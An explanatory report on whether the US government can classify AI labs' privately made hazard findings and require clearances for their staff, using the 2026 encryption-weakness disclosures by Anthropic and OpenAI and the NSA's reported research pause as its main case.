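# Can the US government classify AI hazard findings made by private labs, and clear the people who make them?

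## What is classified information, and why are private AI findings a hard case?

In the United States, classified information is information that the federal government has formally decided to protect from disclosure because its release could harm national defense or foreign relations. Most of it originates inside the government, as war plans, intelligence reports or weapon designs. Much of the rest comes from contractors who accepted government rules when they took government money. AI companies have recently begun to produce sensitive findings that no agency commissioned. Their researchers and models can find weaknesses in the encryption that banks and armies rely on, and the companies have warned that a model's answers could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. Whether the government can classify these findings, and who inside the company could keep working with them if it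 did, depends on rules that presidents and Congress wrote mainly for the government's own secrets.

### Three levels and two sources of law

Most US secrets are classified under Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. An executive order is a president's instruction to the agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Officials classify information at one of three levels, based on the harm to national security they could reasonably expect if it got out: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. At every level, the official must be able to identify or describe that damage. If officials have significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, they must not classify it, and if they have significant doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one. Information classified under the order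 is called national security information, a term that distinguishes it from nuclear data.

Presidents have run the classification system by executive order since 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt authorized officials to protect information about military and naval installations. Before that, the armed forces relied on their own regulations. Roosevelt cited a specific statute as his authority. Later presidents have relied on general statutory authority and the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023). The Supreme Court has not settled how far Congress can limit the president's authority over classification. It suggested in *EPA v. Mink* (1973) that Congress could set its own classification procedures, but remarked in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the president's authority over such information comes mainly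 from the Constitution.

The rules can therefore change with each president. A congressionally authorized commission observed in 1997 that, over the previous fifty years, a new order had followed every time a party regained the presidency, except under Kennedy. Obama's order has not followed that pattern. In August 2025, the official who oversees classification submitted the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) under the order's terms, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) still treated the order as the agencies' guidance that December. No new order appears to have replaced it by December 2026. A president who wanted to extend classification further into private research could start by rewriting the order, though the Constitution would still limit what the new version could do.

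Nuclear data falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress first passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954. Both versions define a category called Restricted Data, which broadly covers data on nuclear weapons, on special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Restricted Data differs from information classified under the executive order in two ways. It is secret from the moment anyone originates it, even if no official has decided to classify it, which is why people call it "born secret," and the government need not own or control it. Obama's order leaves Restricted Data to the act.

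Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the law, in December 1945, was narrower. It would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and the law they passed controlled nearly all nuclear information.

### Who decides, and who gets to look

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Only someone with original classification authority can make it. The president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates have this authority, and they can delegate it in writing to other government officials, by name or by position. Working at a private company doesn't give anyone this authority.

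Derivative classification applies an existing classification decision to new material. An engineer at a defense contractor who paraphrases a Secret report in a memo marks the memo Secret, which requires training but no special authority. Agencies also issue classification guides, which list the elements of a subject that officials have already decided to protect, so that people below them can apply the markings. An AI lab employee with a clearance could therefore mark a document that restates a government secret, but could not classify the lab's new discovery on personal judgment alone.

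Under the order, a person needs three things to access classified information: a favorable eligibility decision from an agency, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. The eligibility decision, usually called a personnel clearance, is the government's judgment that a named person may receive classified information up to a set level. Since 1994, Congress has generally required a background check first. To establish a need to know, someone in the executive branch must determine that the person requires the specific information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not by itself entitle someone to see any particular file, and wanting the information for a commercial product would not seem to establish a need to know.

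The need-to-know rule became stricter during the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, when General Leslie Groves limited each worker to the information the job required. The project remained remarkably secret, but Quist records at least one significant delay that the policy caused.

Companies and buildings need government approval too. A facility clearance lets a company receive and hold classified information. A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a room or building that the government has accredited for the most closely held intelligence. A researcher who has the right clearance but no SCIF nearby cannot read that material at work.

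### The default for people outside the system

Outside the nuclear field, information is normally "born in the open," as Zhang and Henderson put it in *AI “Born Secret”?*, and stays open until the government acts to make it secret. Obama's order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. Its penalties, such as a reprimand or the loss of a clearance, apply to government employees and to agencies' contractors, licensees and grantees.

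President Jimmy Carter's 1978 order, which later presidents replaced, was more explicit. It barred officials from classifying private research by people who had no prior access to the classified information in question, unless the government first acquired a proprietary interest in the result. The wording appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), which came out of earlier arguments over cryptographers and inventors who worked outside the government.

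A private person who never had access to classified information, and who signed nothing, is generally free to talk about what they have worked out, but criminal law can still restrict what they disclose. Mulligan and Elsea (2023), in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, describe a set of overlapping statutes rather than a single ban on disclosure, and many of the provisions apply to everyone, not only officials. The main statute, the Espionage Act of 1917, protects information "relating to the national defense." The Supreme Court has read that phrase broadly, and the Act can apply even to information that no agency has marked as classified.

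As written, these laws could apply to a lab's finding. But prosecutors have used them largely against people with authorized access and against foreign agents, and have never charged a traditional news organization for publishing a leak. A researcher who discovers something independently and publishes it as science is very different from the usual defendant. The government also has to prove a guilty state of mind, which for some of the offenses means intent or reason to believe that the information will injure the United States or help a foreign country.

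Prosecution comes after the speech, while a prior restraint is a government order that stops it beforehand. US courts presume such orders unconstitutional, but the presumption is not absolute. In 1979 a federal judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act to temporarily block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

### Why AI labs strain the default

These rules work most smoothly when discoveries of military value come from people already inside the system. Nuclear fission was the major exception. In 1939 and 1940, the physicists who saw that uranium might make a bomb worked mostly at universities. Leo Szilard of Columbia was among the first to press colleagues to withhold papers. At a meeting of a government uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, without government action.

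One of the papers they withheld indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. But withholding papers depended on nearly everyone joining in. An attempt in 1939 had failed, partly because communication with the leading French group was difficult and partly because the Americans did not all agree.

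Like those physicists, AI labs make findings outside the government, with private money and with staff who mostly haven't promised it secrecy, but the labs also have customers. The work that exposes a weak cipher may also make a model better at mathematics, and a model that can write a dangerous laboratory protocol may also answer ordinary biology questions. McMahon's colleagues could not separate nuclear science from nuclear technology, and separating the dangerous capabilities of a general-purpose model from its ordinary ones looks no easier.

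Restricting access to a document may not help much either if the model that wrote it can write it again. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least filter the model's answers. Zhang and Henderson point out that filtering is extremely difficult once a company lets anyone download the model's weights, the numerical values that make it run.

Clearing private labs' staff is another difficulty. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking service, is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters dispatch from December. Private employees often need clearances for sensitive government projects, but the government has rarely used the requirement to restrict theoretical science. US labs employ experts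 from all over the world, and one of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work if it became classified.

Secrecy is also less useful when a competitor is close behind. Estimates cited in the same Geo News story put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math." This is a strong objection to lasting secrecy but a weaker one to a short delay. A few months' head start could help a good deal if defenders use it to fix the systems the finding puts at risk. It would help much less where no fix exists or where replacing the vulnerable systems would take years.

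### Four example findings

The later sections apply each legal regime to the same four hypothetical findings. In each example, the lab used its own money, staff and computers, and drew on no classified material. Nobody involved had access to government secrets or had signed a secrecy agreement with the government.

- **(a) Nuclear design detail.** A model's answer to a user contains detail about the design of a nuclear weapon. The model may have pieced it together from public sources, and nobody at the lab may have read it yet. This is the example closest to the Atomic Energy Act.
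- **(b) A cipher weakness.** Researchers working with a model find a mathematical weakness in a widely used cipher, much as AI labs did with encryption in 2026. An adversary could exploit the finding, but the people who depend on the cipher need to know enough about it to replace the cipher in time.
- **(c) A pathogen protocol.** A model writes a set of laboratory instructions that makes a dangerous pathogen easier to produce. The potential harm may rival that of a nuclear weapon, but the Atomic Energy Act does not cover biology.
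- **(d) A training method.** A lab develops a way of training models that sharply raises their capability. The method injures nobody by itself, and the lab has commercial reasons to keep it from competitors anyway. A dispute with the government would probably be less about publication than about which employees could go on using the method, and in which products.

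## What happened when AI labs found weaknesses in encryption in 2026?

A case very like the cipher weakness in the second example arose in 2026. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and both companies told the US government before they told the public. According to several news organizations, the National Security Agency then asked leading labs to pause this kind of research, and they reportedly did. No public document appears to name a law that required the pause, and no official appears to have said that the government classified the findings.

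### What the labs found

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means replacing an algorithm everywhere people use it, which takes much longer than correcting a programmer's mistake.

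The companies said that the weaknesses don't affect post-quantum cryptography, a family of newer algorithms that rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand a future quantum computer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, has already approved several of these algorithms as replacements. The companies also said that the findings weren't an immediate threat to the public.

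Neither company named the affected algorithms, so outsiders have been guessing. Christopher Soghoian collected their guesses on December 4 in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and said it had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods behind today's web encryption, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, suspected an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one of those curves was "broken," but cryptographers can use that word for an attack that is still far from practical.

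The findings have some outside confirmation. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had briefed the British agency. No independent academic has publicly checked the work, and none could without seeing the methods.

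It is less clear how close the labs came to a practical attack. The Axios journalist Jim VandeHei reported on December 6, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The article doesn't name its sources. Its account is compatible with the official line that there is no immediate threat, but it helps explain why officials didn't want the work to continue as before.

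### The pause

Almost everything known about the pause comes from anonymous sources. VandeHei reports that the labs and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer, and that the administration eventually asked the labs to stop work in this area. Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google nearly stopped its research in November, they said in the dispatch carried by Geo News, and one of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October.

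Other reports differ on how complete the pause was. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a December 3 New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the work and confine anything further to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had complied.

The request seems fairly well supported, since the Times, Axios and Reuters all reported it, although the three may share sources. Its scope is much less certain. One way to reconcile the accounts is that most researchers stopped while a few continued under NSA supervision. The companies' joint statement is consistent with that reading. It doesn't mention a pause, and it says, in the present tense, that the companies test models' cryptographic abilities before release. The NSA, Google and Anthropic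 didn't respond to Reuters' questions, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the statement.

One reported motive was fear of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials worried that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. He points out that the labs handle their own security. Classifying a result limits who may lawfully see it, but the result stays on the company's servers, where it could still be stolen. A pause avoids that risk for future results because the lab doesn't produce them.

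VandeHei also describes something broader, "like a secret regulatory regime," in which the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If he is right, the cryptography pause was part of an existing practice rather than an improvised response to an emergency. But he doesn't identify the models or his sources, and the other reports from that week don't confirm this part of his account.

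### What the public learned, and when

The first public disclosures came on November 30, when Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the post-quantum standards, and The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs. The lattice papers were unrelated to the secret findings, as both companies later said, but for several days many people confused the two.

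The government issued its warning on December 2, when the NSA put out a press release advising the owners of national security systems, which include the networks that hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA's reasons were that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption in use and that quantum computers were already a concern. In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA added that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat." The agencies didn't name any company or algorithm, or mention a pause.

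Eight technology companies backed the call that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Google and the software organization Mozilla sped up their own transitions.

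On December 3, the Financial Times reported that unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning. Late that day, NIST posted a short statement expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards and promising an earlier date for retiring the older standards. Soghoian complained that the statement named no algorithms and seemed to address only the published lattice work.

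The two labs first publicly acknowledged the findings as theirs in a joint statement on December 5. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. They described "close consultation" with the government on what to disclose and when, and said they had stressed the need to move responsibly and quickly. The White House promoted the statement on X, along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and leader of President Trump's task force on AI. Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government essential.

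Consultation could mean that officials gave advice or that they had a veto, and neither side has said which. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details are "sworn to secrecy" and risk losing access to further information if they speak, but he does not say who swore them to secrecy. A company confidentiality agreement would bind employees without any government order, and outside experts who want to keep receiving briefings have a strong reason to stay quiet even without a legal duty.

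The government's joint statement cites Executive Order 14412, which Trump signed in June 2026. But the agencies describe it as an order to speed up the transition to post-quantum cryptography, not as authority to stop anyone's research. The simplest explanation is that the NSA asked and the companies agreed, much as some academic cryptographers agreed to show the agency their papers around 1980. The NSA would not need legal authority for a request that the companies accepted voluntarily.

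### The rules the NSA is considering

The NSA may not want to depend on requests. On December 6, Reuters reported that the agency was weighing three kinds of restriction and had already shared its proposals with AI companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would have to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
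- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed codebreaking.

The labs already do something close to the second and third. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily reported their findings to the government, and they say they are adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A binding rule would matter mainly if a company didn't want to cooperate or stopped cooperating.

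The clearance requirement would change more. Labs now decide who works on cryptography, but under the proposal the government would in effect decide, because it alone grants clearances. Reuters noted that companies with foreign experts would have to seek exemptions or keep key research for American staff. Clearing even the eligible people takes time. A rule that covered only a lab's dedicated codebreaking team might affect a few dozen people, while one that covered anyone training a model to be better at mathematics could affect much of the company.

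Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant the proposals as formal government requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has historically worked to limit the spread of American cryptography. Reuters wrote that a clearance rule, if it took effect, would be the most stringent US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many strong encryption programs.

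By December 7, the evidence for the proposals still came only from the two people who had spoken to Reuters. Later coverage mostly repeated the Reuters report, and Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, wrote that The Next Web had not independently verified it. The proposals had already drawn opposition. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that major companies and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security.

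### The case for restriction

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly defended the government's role. On a podcast released on December 6, he called research into codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when." He also described encryption as something of a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. This position is fairly narrow, since someone could accept it and still object to similar control over a new training method, or think that the government should decide who does the research without wanting the research to stop.

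Another argument for secrecy is that defenders need a long time to act. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other organizations will be slower, because these two are rich, technically expert and knew about the problem early. The NSA warns that the algorithms that devices use to check that their built-in software is genuine can be hard to update, and that some hardware may need replacing. Publishing a working method now would give attackers months or years to use it.

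Stored messages are another reason for caution, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. Switching to a new algorithm protects future messages but not copies already taken, so a method for breaking the old one could still do harm after everyone has migrated. This would justify keeping the method secret for a long time. It is less of a reason to stop looking for other weaknesses, since a rival who found one independently could read the same stored messages.

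### The case for continuing the research

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) makes the opposing case. Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote the article, is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT and a co-founder of the company Duality Technologies. Anthropic and OpenAI cited it in their joint statement to support the point that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They added that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. The argument doesn't depend on the labs' motives, though they have an obvious interest in continuing their own research.

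The case for a long pause depends on how close the adversaries are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, which is most of the estimated 90-day lead over Chinese models. If that estimate is right, a Chinese lab could have a comparable model before even the fastest American companies finish migrating. The lab would still have to look for the weakness and use the computing power needed to find it, and the American models involved were unreleased, so the real gap may be longer. Still, a pause that lasts most of a year looks hard to defend on these numbers unless rivals would catch up mainly through theft.

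Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. His main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the Clinton administration proposed in 1993, with government agencies holding the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. The episode shows that outsiders can catch mistakes the government misses. But few people relied on Clipper when Blaze published, whereas much of the internet relies on the algorithms now in doubt.

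Anthropic published the lattice papers on November 30, and by December 4 outside cryptographers had examined them and judged them interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Nobody could do the same for the secret findings, and rumors spread instead. Soghoian worries that the resulting panic will push organizations into a rushed migration that costs more and takes important systems down. More detail might have calmed some organizations, but it might also have helped attackers. Even a useful warning reveals something about the secret attack. Valsorda drew conclusions about it just from which algorithms the NSA had flagged.

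Castro defends responsible disclosure, in which researchers first tell the people who can fix a problem. He doesn't ask labs to publish every attack immediately, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods. The disagreement is mostly about whether the search for new weaknesses should continue, who may take part, and whether the NSA should make those decisions.

The NSA both breaks codes and protects American systems, so if it learned of a new weakness first, it could exploit the weakness as well as fix it. Castro recalls that the 2013 Snowden disclosures exposed NSA efforts to influence a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys. NIST later withdrew the standard. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of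 encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in any decision to keep such a weakness secret.

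## Can an agency classify a lab's own research under the executive order?

An agency usually can't classify a lab's research if the lab did the work with its own staff and money and keeps the rights to it. The agency can classify what its own people write about the finding, and it would probably treat the copy the lab sent in as classified too. The lab's original notes stay outside the order unless the government acquires some ownership or control of them.

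The 2009 order still sets the rules. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) confirmed this in August 2026 in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

### The four conditions

Under Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an agency has to meet four conditions before it can classify something for the first time:

- An official with original classification authority makes the decision.
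- The government owns the information, produced it or controls it, or someone else produced it for the government.
- The information falls into at least one of eight listed categories.
- The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The order's categories are broad, so a lab can't count on them to exclude its work. They explicitly include cryptology, which covers the cipher weakness. They also include vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure "relating to the national security," which would cover a flaw in the software that runs a military network. The pathogen protocol would fall under the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, a term that the order takes from a surveillance statute and that includes biological weapons. For the training method, an agency would have to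 rely on "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security," which could describe much of AI research.

Officials could also easily describe the damage from publishing a cipher attack or pathogen protocol. The damage from publishing the training method is harder to describe, because it depends on what someone later does with a better model. An official could still argue that a foreign military would use the method to improve its own systems. The order forbids classifying information to restrain competition, so an agency couldn't classify research simply to protect one American lab's lead over another.

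The condition about ownership and control would stop an agency from classifying a lab's own research. The order also includes this condition in its definition of "information," which covers only knowledge and documents that the government owns, produced or controls, or that someone produced for it. A lab's unreported finding therefore isn't "information" under the order.

### What counts as control

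It is usually clear who wrote a document and who owns it, so a dispute would probably be about control. The order doesn't define "control," but its implementing regulation, *Reporting and Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as "the authority of the agency that originates information," or of its successor, to regulate access to that information. When a private lab originates a finding, no agency has control of it under this definition.

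The CIA's own rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1908.02 Definitions*, define control slightly differently, as either ownership or the agency's legal authority to regulate access. Both definitions assume that the agency already has some authority over the information before classifying it. Otherwise the condition would limit nothing, because an agency could classify whatever it liked and then cite the classification as proof of control.

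A NASA rule from 1979, last amended in 2013, also implies that private information can remain outside the government's control after an agency has read it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1203.405 Proprietary information* covers a proposal that NASA declines to support but would want to classify "if it were under Government jurisdiction." NASA is supposed to explain its reasons and tell the contractor to protect the proposal while another agency gives an advisory opinion. If NASA can't identify a suitable agency, it should tell the contractor that the proposal isn't under NASA's jurisdiction for classification and should go to ISOO's director. The rule would make little sense if receiving a proposal were enough to give NASA control of it.

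A government lawyer could answer that the main definition of control is meant to determine which agency handles a document, not to decide what the government can do to outsiders. Obama's order also lacks the sentence in President Carter's order that expressly protected private research. But the ownership-or-control condition remains, and the agency would still need to explain how it met that condition.

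It's less clear who could make the agency explain. The attorney general can interpret the order when an agency head or ISOO's director asks, but the order gives private parties no rights they can enforce against the government. A lab might not get a court to consider the question until the government tried to stop a publication or prosecute someone.

### Basic research and the 1985 directive

The order bars agencies from classifying basic scientific research that is not "clearly related to the national security." A general theorem in number theory would probably be protected, at least until someone used it to attack a cipher that the military relies on, but a working attack almost certainly wouldn't be. The order doesn't define basic research, and the officials who want to classify a result also judge how closely it relates to national security.

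AI researchers might also look to NSDD-189, a Reagan administration directive. Before it was issued, the government had used export controls and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, according to *Physics Today*. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), as the directive is titled, established that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security requires control, agencies are supposed to classify the work rather than impose a vaguer restriction, although other statutes can still apply. Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, later reaffirmed the policy in a Pentagon memo, according to the First Amendment Coalition.

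NSDD-189 gives very little protection to an AI company that pays for its own research. It covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and it excludes proprietary research. A training method that a lab funds itself and hides from competitors is neither federally funded nor fundamental research.

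The directive limits how an agency may restrict research it funds, so a university cryptographer with a federal grant who collaborates with the lab is better protected than the lab. But the directive also tells agencies to review their grants periodically for potential classification, which Physics Today called a loophole. It gives agencies no new power over research they don't fund.

### What happens when a lab reports a cipher weakness

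Suppose a lab with no government contract, grant or license discovers the cipher weakness and sends the NSA a written report, much as VandeHei says the labs told the agency about their progress in 2026. The NSA would then likely have its own analysis and a copy of the report, while the lab would have its original notes. These three sets of documents have different legal statuses, even if they all describe the same mathematics.

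**The agency's analysis.** An NSA mathematician might check the attack, estimate the computing power it needs and list the military systems that rely on the cipher. The government produced this work, it concerns cryptology, and the damage from releasing it is easy to describe, so an official with the right authority can classify it. The lab has no right to see it. The official is supposed to mark which portions are classified, so a paragraph that only restates the lab's report would be harder to justify classifying than the list of vulnerable systems. Even the NSA's confirmation of the attack could be sensitive, because an adversary would learn from it that the method was worth building.

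The NSA's copy of the report probably becomes a federal record, since the regulation defines records to include documents that an agency receives. The NSA can also decide who on its own staff may open the file. It could argue that this amounts to control, and in practice it might well mark the copy Secret or Top Secret. The better reading seems to be that holding a copy isn't enough, because the NSA did not originate the report and control is defined as authority over information rather than possession of a document.

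This may matter less than it seems to, because the NSA has other ways to keep its copy from the public. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a lab's unpublished attack might qualify. The order also allows an agency to classify the report after someone has requested it, if the report meets the usual conditions and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision document by document.

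The lab wrote the original notes, owns them and keeps them on its own servers. Sending a copy to the NSA doesn't change any of that. The executive order doesn't prevent the lab's foreign employees from reading the notes, or the lab from discussing them with other companies.

The government's strongest argument is that officials classify information rather than particular documents. If the NSA classified the mathematics in its copy, the same mathematics might be classified wherever it appeared. Derivative classification works this way when a contractor paraphrases a secret report. But the lab's researchers wrote their notes first and didn't paraphrase anything from the government, and the order's definition of information covers only material that the government owns, controls or had a part in producing.

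The answer could change if the lab assigned the government rights in the finding, signed an agreement letting the NSA regulate access to it, or did more work at the agency's request. If the NSA asked the lab to try the attack on a second cipher, for example, the results could count as information produced "for" the government, and the order doesn't require payment. This could be a problem for the small research teams that, according to press reports in December 2026, were to continue cryptography work in close coordination with the NSA. Whether their results belong to the companies alone would depend on terms that haven't been published.

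A briefing from the agency to the lab also has a drawback. Suppose the NSA clears two of the lab's researchers and tells them which variant of the attack works best. Anything they write that incorporates that advice is derivatively classified. It may soon be hard to tell which of their ideas came from the lab and which from the agency, so a lab would be wise to date and store its original notes before the briefing.

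A source in the Geo News story warned that the government might classify non-American cryptographers' work and deny them access to it. Under the current order, the government could do this only if it owned the work, controlled it or had a part in producing it. An agreement or a contract could meet that condition, but a rule declaring a lab's existing notes classified would need some other legal basis.

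### The stricter rule for contractors

A company that already holds a classified contract has additional duties, even for research unrelated to the contract. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification* covers material that a contractor originates and believes may need classification. The contractor must protect the material as though it were already classified, mark it as awaiting a decision and send it to the interested agency. Under the order, the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The order's referral rule also applies to an agency's employees, licensees, certificate holders and grantees.

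To protect a cipher attack "as though classified," a company would presumably have to move the work off its ordinary systems and keep it from anyone without a clearance, including people who helped discover the attack. The company may still mark the material as proprietary, unless the work drew on government material or earlier deliverables. The duty begins when the contractor believes the information may need protection, so a company has some incentive not to examine the question too closely.

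The contractor may have to safeguard information that the agency ultimately can't classify. To be eligible for classification under the regulation, the information must incorporate classified information that the contractor previously received. The government must also own or control at least part of it, or have had it produced. A contractor that found a cipher weakness without using any classified information should therefore get its work back unclassified. Carter's old order offered similar protection. The regulation has a separate provision for privately generated nuclear data.

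The 30-day limit may not prevent a longer wait. The contractor must protect the material until it receives a final decision, and neither the order nor the regulation releases it automatically if the agency is late. ISOO reported in August 2026 that the government's classification appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting, and that over half had arisen because agencies missed their deadlines. Those deadlines were for a different task, responding to appeals and declassification requests, but the delays are a reason to doubt that every agency would answer a lab within a month.

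A contractor can formally challenge a classification decision in writing. If it gets no written answer within 60 days, it can seek help from its supervising security agency, and if it has no response after 120 days, it can go to the appeals panel. It must keep protecting the information in the meantime. The order allows only people authorized to hold the information to make this kind of challenge. An uncleared researcher whose report the NSA had classified could request a declassification review as a member of the public, but the wait is long.

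### What binds someone without a clearance

The order's penalties don't apply to a lab with no government ties, so a researcher who wanted to publish would worry mainly about criminal law. Two of the three most important provisions of the US criminal code come from the Espionage Act. The third covers cryptographic information, and Congress first passed it in 1950.

| Provision | Conduct | Information covered | State of mind |
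|---|---|---|---|
| Section 793(d) and (e) | Giving it to someone not entitled to receive it, or withholding it from an official who is | Documents and information relating to the national defense | Willful; for information not in a document or other object, also reason to believe it could injure the US or help a foreign nation |
| Section 794(a) | Giving it to a foreign government or its agents | Documents and information relating to the national defense | Intent or reason to believe the recipient will use it to injure the US or help a foreign nation |
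| Section 798 | Giving it to an unauthorized person, publishing it, or using it against US interests | Classified information about government codes, ciphers and communications intelligence | Knowing and willful |

Sections 793 and 798 carry up to ten years in prison. Section 794 is the obvious charge against a lab employee who sold a cipher attack to a foreign intelligence service, and it carries up to life in prison, or death in some cases.

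Publishing the attack at a conference would be much harder to prosecute under section 793. The government would have to show that the finding related to the national defense and that the audience was not entitled to receive it. Courts have often used the classification rules to decide who is entitled, but those rules are little help when the document is a lab's own unclassified paper. An official could demand the notes, but it is hard to see what would entitle them to a private company's property.

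The meaning of "national defense" is also uncertain. The Supreme Court read the term broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), but in *United States v. Heine* (1945) an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on American aviation compiled from public sources. Later courts have generally looked at whether the government closely held the information. A lab's unpublished attack isn't public, as Heine's sources were, but the government can't have closely held an attack it never knew about.

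Reporting the finding could weaken that defense. Once the NSA has a copy, restricts it and warns the lab about the danger, a prosecutor can argue that the information is now closely held by the government and that the researcher knew publication might cause harm. A lab that reported its discovery could therefore be in a worse position than one that published without telling anyone.

Section 798 poses a more specific risk for cryptographers. It covers publication, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the publisher meant to harm the country. It also has its own definition of classified information, separate from the executive order's, which covers anything a US agency has specifically designated for limited or restricted distribution for reasons of national security. The definition doesn't require the government to own or control the information. An agency could argue that it designated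 the mathematics itself, including the version in the lab's notes, when it restricted its own copy of the report.

There are good answers to this argument. Section 798 covers the codes and ciphers "of the United States or any foreign government," and a researcher could argue that a public algorithm used by banks and messaging apps doesn't belong to any government, even if agencies also use it. A court might also hesitate to let an official make publishing a private discovery a crime by classifying a copy of it, especially given the First Amendment. No one appears to have been prosecuted under section 798 for publishing an independent discovery, so the question remains untested.

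A classification marking also doesn't establish a violation of the Espionage Act, because the government still has to prove each element of the offense. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations criticized a Patent Office form that told applicants that publishing material with classification markings would "of course" violate the Act. The committee called this a misstatement of the law.

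### The four example findings

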